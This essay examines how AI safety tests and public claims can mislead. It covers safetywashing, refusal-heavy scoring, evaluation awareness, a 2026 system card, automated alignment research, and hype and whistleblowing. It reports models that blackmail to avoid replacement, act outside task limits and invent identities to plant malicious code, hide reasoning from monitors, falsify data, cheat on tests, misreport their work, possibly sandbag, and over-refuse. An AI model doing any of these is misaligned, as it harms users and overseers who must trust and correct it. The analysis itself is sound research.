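Leike based most of his optimism on test results, and most other claims of progress in AI safety also rest on tests. Researchers want to know how a model would behave in any situation, including one where it could do serious damage. But they can't put it in charge of a power grid to see whether it would abuse the position, so they rely on a proxy measure, such as a test score, that stands in for a safety property they can't measure directly.

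Researchers generally treat a model as safe if it refuses to answer harmful questions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 harmful questions, and further training raises the number its model refuses from 800 to 990. The model may have become less willing to help with anything harmful, or it may only have learned to recognise questions worded like those on the list. It may also now refuse harmless questions, which aren't on the list, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

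OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, also covers a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores for resisting hostile inputs may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, gives a method for finding the benchmarks that make this easy.

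They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. To do this, they converted the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks to a common scale and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

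For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
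| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
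| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. A developer could probably have raised its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

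The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Researchers often measure calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Another model always gives 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.05 because the score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

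An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores on it correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer people, whatever the reason. But the score can't show whether safety research helped, or whether safety is keeping up with the new dangers that come with capability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

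### What later studies found

Two years later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It measured capability with two exam-style benchmarks. Among these models, the more capable ones completed more customer service tasks, with a correlation of 60%. But they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, and were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks.

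These correlations can change a lot with the choice of models. An early comparison of seven models suggested that those better at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. The correlation was 2% with 18 models. The link between capability and blackmail or leaking also weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models, though they couldn't rule out chance. The percentages in the 2024 study might also shift with different models, but correlations above 80% across 26 models are very unlikely to be due to chance.

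Some benchmarks also reward incompetence. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks when asked, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the safest by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable. In another test, which involved judging whether records of agents' behaviour were safe, it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records. A company's choice of the safest model could therefore depend on which benchmark it used.

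Incompetence can make old models look safer than new ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may do worse than GPT-2 on a test of dangerous outputs because GPT-2 can't design a weapon. A safety score can therefore worsen while safeguards improve, just as it can improve without any progress on safeguards. More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict.

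### Automated auditing

A fixed list of questions covers few situations, and developers can train on it. Much of Leike's evidence came from automated auditing, in which an auditor model invents new situations instead. For example, to find out whether the model being tested would hide a mistake from its employer, the auditor might invent a company, play the other employees, and make up the results of the model's tool calls. The auditor can adapt to the model's responses, and a judge model then scores the transcript.

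Researchers can run thousands of these conversations, far more than people could conduct or read. The result measures how often one auditor can provoke behaviour that one judge recognises as misbehaviour. That rate may fall because the model has improved, or because the auditor's scenarios have become less effective or the judge overlooks a new kind of misbehaviour.

The judge's accuracy is hard to measure too. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether models can tell safe records of agents' behaviour from unsafe ones, and about 53% of its records are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a judge catches with the share of the records it flags that are actually unsafe. A judge that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right about 53% of the time, which gives it a combined score of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat those of five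 of the 21 models they tested, although all five had some ability to tell safe from unsafe.

Evaluation awareness can distort the result even if the auditor and judge work well. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 80% of the tests, they will measure 2%. Misbehaviour will appear to have fallen by 60%, even though customers encounter it as often as before.

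Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks a situation is invented might do something harmful because it believes nobody can get hurt. Researchers therefore need to know how awareness changes a model's behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "our most aligned model" in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The system card compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the models carried out computer tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated to provoke mistakes, but every task had a safe solution. Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

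Those figures are for models without OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default, and with it the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The first comparison shows more about how the models behave on their own, and the second is closer to what users would experience.

Some of the other improvements look larger because of how OpenAI chose the tests. Astra refused 97.3% of a set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had used attacker models to write these prompts to defeat its earlier models. Suppose two equally robust models each fall for a random 10% of tricks. If a test contains only the tricks that beat the first model, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that adapt to a model's answers and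 that it hadn't used in training, and Astra was still more robust.

Two tests of whether Astra stays within its assigned task gave different results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used automated auditing to simulate hard hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for other people's software and invented identities to get the code accepted. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 2 of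 500 runs.

The first result alone would suggest that Astra respects the limits of its task. The second suggests that this depends on how clearly they are stated. OpenAI warned that the zero in its own test didn't show that Astra would respect every real-world boundary.

Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. AISI faced the opposite problem. It couldn't tell whether Astra would attack real targets, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated.

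### Less to read in the model's reasoning

Researchers often learn why a model misbehaved from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra writes less of this reasoning than Sol and more often leaves out the incriminating parts. It is also much better at controlling what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI asked models who the "masked man on the white horse" was and told them to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

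OpenAI says it did not intend this change, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The change makes it harder to catch a model that deliberately does badly, because deliberate failure looks like a lack of ability from outside. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, but the tests that could refute it are less reliable with Astra.

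OpenAI also had some reassuring evidence. Most of the evasion occurred when testers told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. OpenAI was also open about the reduced monitorability, which its *Safety overview* (2026) puts in the same short list as the improved alignment.

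The two findings are hard to separate because some of the evidence for better alignment depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, which it did 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The monitor judged the models partly by their reasoning, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. To explain the whole fall, the share it caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. Nobody has shown that large a drop in detection on these tasks, but a smaller one would still make the improvement look greater than it is.

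Evaluation awareness that the model mentions probably doesn't explain the fall either. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded all of these tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model that writes less may also notice a test without mentioning it. A commentary on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, questions whether some of Astra's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

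The computer-use result should depend less on the model's reasoning, because an unauthorised purchase is visible whatever the model writes. The improvement from 18.8% to 3.4% is therefore some of OpenAI's better evidence that Astra is safer per task, though only for the kinds of task tested.

### Ten times as many tasks

Heavier use could outweigh Astra's lower failure rate. Suppose a company gave Sol 1,000 tasks like those in the computer-use test. Sol's 18.8% failure rate would mean 188 misaligned outcomes. If the company trusted Astra with 10,000 such tasks, a 3.4% failure rate would mean 340, about 80% more. With the confirmation policy, the total would rise from 80 with Sol to 300 with Astra, an increase of 275%.

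| | Sol, 1,000 tasks | Astra, 10,000 tasks | Change in total | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation policy | 188 | 340 | +81% | 5.5 times |
| With confirmation policy | 80 | 300 | +275% | 2.7 times |

The real totals would be much lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that tend to cause failures. The percentages would still hold if the failure rates on ordinary tasks fell in the same proportion, but we don't know whether they did. A count also gives every failure equal weight. Without the policy, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none, so the total harm could fall even if the number of failures rose.

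For a business with a fixed amount of work, this is progress, because switching to Astra would cut failures by about 82% without the policy, or 63% with it. To judge whether it is progress overall, a regulator responsible for everyone's losses would need to know how much more work people will give the model once they hear that it is safer.

### When AI does the safety research

Leike hopes that AI systems will eventually do most alignment research. They would then design many of the tests, run them, and help interpret the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage anything.

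Their main concern is the kind of fuzzy task on which Leike's team made little progress. People can check whether the code for an experiment works, but they may systematically misjudge what the experiment shows about a future model. If people train an AI to do research by rewarding work they approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss.

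An AI doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is about. Current models already make cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can usually catch errors like these, but that will be harder when nobody can easily verify the work's conclusions.

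Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers run ten studies, and each gives a reassuring result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

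Now suppose all ten studies assume the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, a scheming model would pass all ten as easily as a safe one. The chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is then about 17%. AIs that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they are copies of one model, and they can produce so many studies that people can't trace all the connections between them.

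In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

People who favour automation can fairly reply that human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors, and that the field checks little of their work. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person judged it, but it suggests that the human standard is not very high.

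AI models that do research may also be getting more honest. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Apollo Research found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra never falsified data in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do. AISI separately found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. These results suggest that deliberate sabotage is less likely, though the doubts about evaluation awareness still apply. They don't weaken the argument about honest mistakes, which already assumes there is no sabotage.

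Automation is on firmer ground where people can check the answer. In research on whether weak models can supervise strong ones, one common measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the strong model trained by the weak one scores 84%, the method has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80% of the gap. An AI agent can try hundreds of methods to raise this figure, and people can check the best one on new problems because they know the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI agents already do useful work of this kind, but they doubt that a high score shows people could supervise a superintelligence in the same way.

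Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI models the early records of finished research projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends. People could then compare the models' conclusions with the original teams' findings. If the models were usually right, and their errors were no more alike than those of human teams, the argument would be much weaker.

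### Why imperfect measures are still useful

If researchers stopped using proxies, they would have to judge progress by impressions, which wishful thinking can distort even more easily. They would also have nothing to check forecasts of progress against.

Proxies are also better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. OpenAI's zero on the planted target was weak evidence about other situations, but AISI's 12% showed that Astra could go outside its task in at least one kind of simulation. We know that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor only because OpenAI had measured the same thing in its earlier models.

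Navaie compares safety research to clinical trials, which can't cover every patient or remove all risk but still make claims about medicines easier to check and dispute. Trials depend on rules to do this, and some similar rules for AI tests would take little effort to follow. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Developers can create some tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did for several of its tests of Astra. They can also publish the rate of evaluation awareness with each result, and say whether they chose the test cases because an older model had failed them.

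With these precautions, even a narrow proxy can support a useful forecast. For example, someone could give a 70% chance that OpenAI's next leading model will take malicious actions in fewer than 5% of runs when AISI's simulation uses new scenarios that OpenAI hasn't seen. A result of 15% would show that the hoped-for improvement had not happened, though a result of 3% would not prove that the model was aligned.

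## What do promotion and publicity do to public claims about safety?

Most people learn about a new model from a launch announcement, an interview or a news story rather than from its system card, and these can make the safety results sound more reassuring or more alarming than the card does. Sociologists studied this process in medicine and engineering long before anyone made claims about the safety of language models.

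### How promises attract money and allies

Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, separates two meanings of "promise". A person can promise to do something, which creates an obligation. A technology can also show promise, which only means people expect good results from it. Her example is an argument on Twitter about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society, accused the scientist David Keith of promising that it would be cheap and technically easy. Keith wasn't aware of having promised anything, and in his book he had gone on to describe the dangers.

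Expectations can bring in money even when nobody has made a commitment. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced research on how this happens. It argues that expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators, then build "mutually binding obligations and agendas" (quoted by Nerlich).

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) describes how a promise turns into a requirement. At the Dutch company AKZO, for example, expectations about a research project shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle in which someone offers a vague picture of what might be possible, others turn it into specific functions and fund a project, and the results lead to new promises. The gap between promise and results may shrink with each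 round, but not always, and sometimes the expectations suddenly collapse.

Overselling is a particular danger when results take decades. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out that promoters have to convince several audiences long before they have anything to show. In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI expressed hope for a solution and pledged computing power, but the pledge was not very binding.

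A promise that attracts money can still be accurate. The leaders of the Human Genome Project won public funding with a bold forecast and then finished early. If a claim benefits the person making it, we should check it more carefully, but we can't assume it is wrong.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the makers of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, describes in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) how confidence in a technology varies with distance from it. The people who make and test a technology know it best, but they are often unsure about it because they have seen what goes wrong. People who use it without making it have fewer doubts. Those furthest away, such as opponents and supporters of a rival technology, are also doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the users are in a trough between two peaks.

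For an AI monitor, an engineer who watched it miss three attacks last week might be on the first peak. A bank manager who bought the monitor after reading a two-page summary would be in the trough, and a campaigner who opposes AI in banking would be on the second peak.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy makers, and held discussion groups with the public. People close to the laboratory work had more doubts about whether xenotransplantation would ever help patients, yet scientists also made confident public claims about it.

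Brown and Michael explain this by saying that the scientist has two roles. As a researcher, she knows how uncertain the results are. As an entrepreneur, she uses the same results to attract investment, so she behaves like someone in the trough. She may not feel any contradiction. If the share price rises, she benefits soon, while investors and patients suffer most of the harm if the treatment fails years later.

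By the time of the interviews, enthusiasm for xenotransplantation had faded and stem cells were the new hope. The interviewees closest to the research tended to expect the same disappointment again, while those further away were more likely to think that stem cells were different. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, those closest to the research were taking the outside view.

Brown and Michael had only what they call a "small fieldwork snapshot", and they presented their model as a preliminary sketch. The trough also describes who is confident without showing who is right. An engineer can overrate something she built because she is attached to it, or underrate it because she is so familiar with its faults.

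Some evidence already described fits the pattern. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle far lower than its engineers did, and in Field's survey, people who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to think they could always switch off a badly behaved AI. For AI companies, the trough would predict that safety researchers have more doubts than customers and investors. It would also predict that chief executives are confident, which fits less well because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic often warn about their own technology.

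### From journal article to newspaper

The best-known study of how claims change on their way to the public comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

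They counted three kinds of exaggeration, always measured against the journal article. A press release might give readers more direct advice than the article did, claim that one thing caused another when the researchers had found only a correlation, or apply results from animals to people.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
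|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In many cases, the exaggeration that people often blame on journalists was already in the university's press release. The universities seem to have gained little from it, since Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases led to more news coverage.

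The study can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because Sumner and colleagues only observed what people had written. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office may oversell it again to a reporter. Some findings may also tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate.

How much accurate press releases would help depends on what causes the exaggeration in news stories. If every press release led to the same number of stories, about 39% of stories in the table's second row would contain the exaggeration (0.33 × 0.81 + 0.67 × 0.18). If press releases cause the whole difference between 81% and 18%, making them all accurate would cut this share to 18%. If the scientists' enthusiasm causes the difference, accurate press releases might change nothing.

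The comparison also uses the journal article as its standard, so it misses any exaggeration in the article itself. This would be a bigger weakness in a similar study of AI. Outside reviewers have usually checked a medical article before a press officer summarises it, whereas an AI developer usually writes both the announcement and the system card, and chooses many of the tests.

### Launch announcements and system cards

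Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and said in the announcement, *Introducing Claude 4*, that it had tested the model extensively to "minimize risk and maximize safety". The system card, published the same day, describes a test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

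The announcement didn't mention blackmail, so someone who read only that could have come away too reassured. News coverage did mention it, and the test became one of the most widely reported AI safety results of the year. Headlines had little room to explain how artificial the scenario was, so people who read nothing else could have been too alarmed.

That September, Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned frontier model yet" and listed several kinds of bad behaviour it had reduced. It explained only in the system card that the model had said it might be in a test in about 13% of the automated auditing transcripts. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more in some cases. Anthropic still thought the model had improved a great deal, but these findings gave readers reason to be less sure of the size of the improvement.

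OpenAI was more forthcoming in its August 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, which gave the remaining rate of deception as well as the improvement. It reported that deception, by OpenAI's measure, had fallen from 4.8% of responses with the earlier model o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5, and said that more work remained.

OpenAI was also open about the main drawback of GPT-6 Astra, its "most aligned" model of September 2026. According to Mother Jones, the company's head of preparedness for self-improving AI called this drawback "an important decrease in monitorability".

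A phrase such as "most aligned" compares a model only with earlier ones. If one model fails a safety test 40% of the time and the next fails 30% of the time, the developer can truthfully call the second its safest yet. It can make the same claim about later models that fail 25% and then 20% of the time. A customer deciding whether to let the model send emails unsupervised needs the failure rate, which is usually in the system card.

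These four launches don't show how common the gap is, because they aren't a random sample. To measure it, researchers could copy Sumner's method. They would collect every launch by the main developers in one year, list the safety claims in each announcement, and ask two readers to compare each claim with the system card. The readers should also count claims that made a model sound more dangerous than the tests suggested.

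The examples are weak evidence of deceit, since the companies published the unfavourable results themselves, usually on the same day. But the reassuring version reaches more people than the qualifications do.

### Insiders who speak up

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Mother Jones reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by building models that could rapidly improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, largely agreed in public and wrote that the company's staff really do believe AI could kill everyone.

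Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the chance that AI development goes "very, very badly" at 25%, and Coxon did not reveal that the company privately thought the risk was higher than it admitted. The dispute was mainly about whether a company with that view should keep developing AI, rather than about the accuracy of the estimate. Coxon accused Anthropic of knowingly accepting a risk on everyone's behalf.

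David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a few weeks later bears more directly on safety claims, because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In his resignation essay, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, he argued that OpenAI's safety culture was not careful enough. After three and a half years there, he could not recall a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

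Robinson also said in an interview that alignment was a scientific problem rather than an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to do it. On Olah's scale, that makes alignment harder than building the steam engine and perhaps harder than the Apollo program. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries far more about extinction than Robinson does, thinks even Robinson underestimates the problem.

Some of his former colleagues agreed with him. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that safety practices from a year earlier were no longer enough. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regretted helping to popularise the phrase "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. He thought it had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon"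 disagreed, arguing that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment.

The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared in Axios on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

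Anthropic had sounded more confident in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the risk report also covered an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily. The August assurance and the November doubts may concern different models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

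The companies themselves acknowledged safety problems. Sam Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. In response to Mills, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

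### How much can resignations tell us?

Public resignation letters about safety overrepresent worried staff, because someone who thinks the company is handling safety well has no reason to write one. Suppose two companies have 1,000 researchers each. At the first, 50 are very worried and 10% of them resign in protest. At the second, 500 are very worried and 1% of them do. Each company produces five alarming letters, although ten times as many people are very worried at the second.

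People also leave for several reasons at once. One Anthropic researcher left in February 2026 partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

The sources for the November article have a similar problem. Two dozen people are a small part of two companies that employ thousands, and those who contact a reporter are probably more worried than average. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also points out that the article doesn't name the employees who feared that executives would put profit first, or include a response from executives.

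Selection can also hide worries. The most worried people may never have joined, and employees who stay may own shares, fear losing their jobs, or think they can do more good from inside. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be much more informative, especially if it asked for the probability that a particular safeguard would fail by a particular date.

Robinson's testimony still counts for more than one response in such a survey. He isn't mainly worried about extinction, so it is harder to accuse him of having made up his mind before he arrived. He also made a claim that OpenAI could easily disprove by naming any aviation or nuclear safety specialists on its staff.

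### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Many critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. GPT-2 could write convincing fake news, but it was very weak by today's standards.

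In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI announced a restricted model a week later. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Kutuzov (2026), in *Particularly dangerous*, asked whether they were just trying to build public interest.

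The media have their own reasons to spread warnings about AI. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. A frightening story can promote a technology almost as well as a hopeful one, since both imply that the technology will change everything.

Other critics suspect that companies want to shape the law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it and burden smaller rivals. Amodei denied this and pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's new AI safety law. That support weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, though a company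 can still prefer rules it already finds easy to follow.

The technical claims in a warning are easier to check than the motive behind it. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had much better evidence for its warning about Mythos than OpenAI had for its warning about GPT-2, because Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The makers of that software can check whether the flaws exist. If they do, the danger is real even if the company benefits from the publicity.

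Costly actions are better evidence of a company's motives than warnings are. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. A delay costs money and gives rivals time, though a restricted launch can also make a product seem exclusive. Anthropic's stock market prospectus is weaker evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, it listed "existential risks to humanity" among the dangers to the business, but companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks and may face lawsuits if they don't.

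On the day Mills's article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading, as IBTimes UK noted. One morning's fall is only weak evidence against the idea that frightening news reliably raises the value of AI companies, since share prices fall for many reasons.

People who call the warnings hype can have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the fears a distraction, although he also said the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips that AI companies buy.

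### Powerful, dangerous and under control

The charge that companies play down safety problems is compatible with the charge that they play up danger. A company can exaggerate what its product can do and also understate how hard it is to make that product safe, and both errors make the business look more valuable.

Suppose investors think a company's next model could earn $20 billion a year if customers can use it safely, and put the chance of safe use at 50%. Its expected revenue is then $10 billion a year. If the company persuades them that the model is powerful enough to earn $30 billion, expected revenue rises to $15 billion. If it also persuades them that the chance of safe use is 80%, expected revenue rises to $24 billion. But if investors come to believe that a model this powerful has only a 10% chance of being safe to use, its expected revenue is $3 billion.

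The most profitable message is therefore that the product is powerful enough to be dangerous and that the company can handle it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. In the same week, OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, and Anthropic updated its models partly because customers had found that they refused requests too readily.

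Marketing, rather than sincere alarm, can explain a warning that comes with a solution. But it is a poor explanation for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence, or for Altman's admission that unreleased models were misaligned. Those statements give customers and investors reasons to stay away.

If a company has exaggerated its model's abilities, researchers may have more time to solve its safety problem than the company claimed, but the problem is no easier to solve. A chief executive who warns loudly about AI may still be far too optimistic about how soon his company will make it safe.

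### What officials say and do

Some officials have dismissed the risk. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026 because China would not stop. If China pulled ahead, he said, "nothing else matters", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. He did not claim that the technology was safe, but he feared losing to China more.

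The same administration has been more cautious in practice. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and a Commerce Department directive had already led Anthropic to withdraw access to two of its models. An official's speech may be a poor guide to how dangerous the government thinks a model is, just as a launch announcement can differ from what the system card reports.

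Politicians can also exaggerate alarm. After the November article, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that delaying action until the following year was indefensible and described the alarm as nearly universal. But Mills had reported the views of more than two dozen sources and noted that some insiders believed the problems could be fixed.

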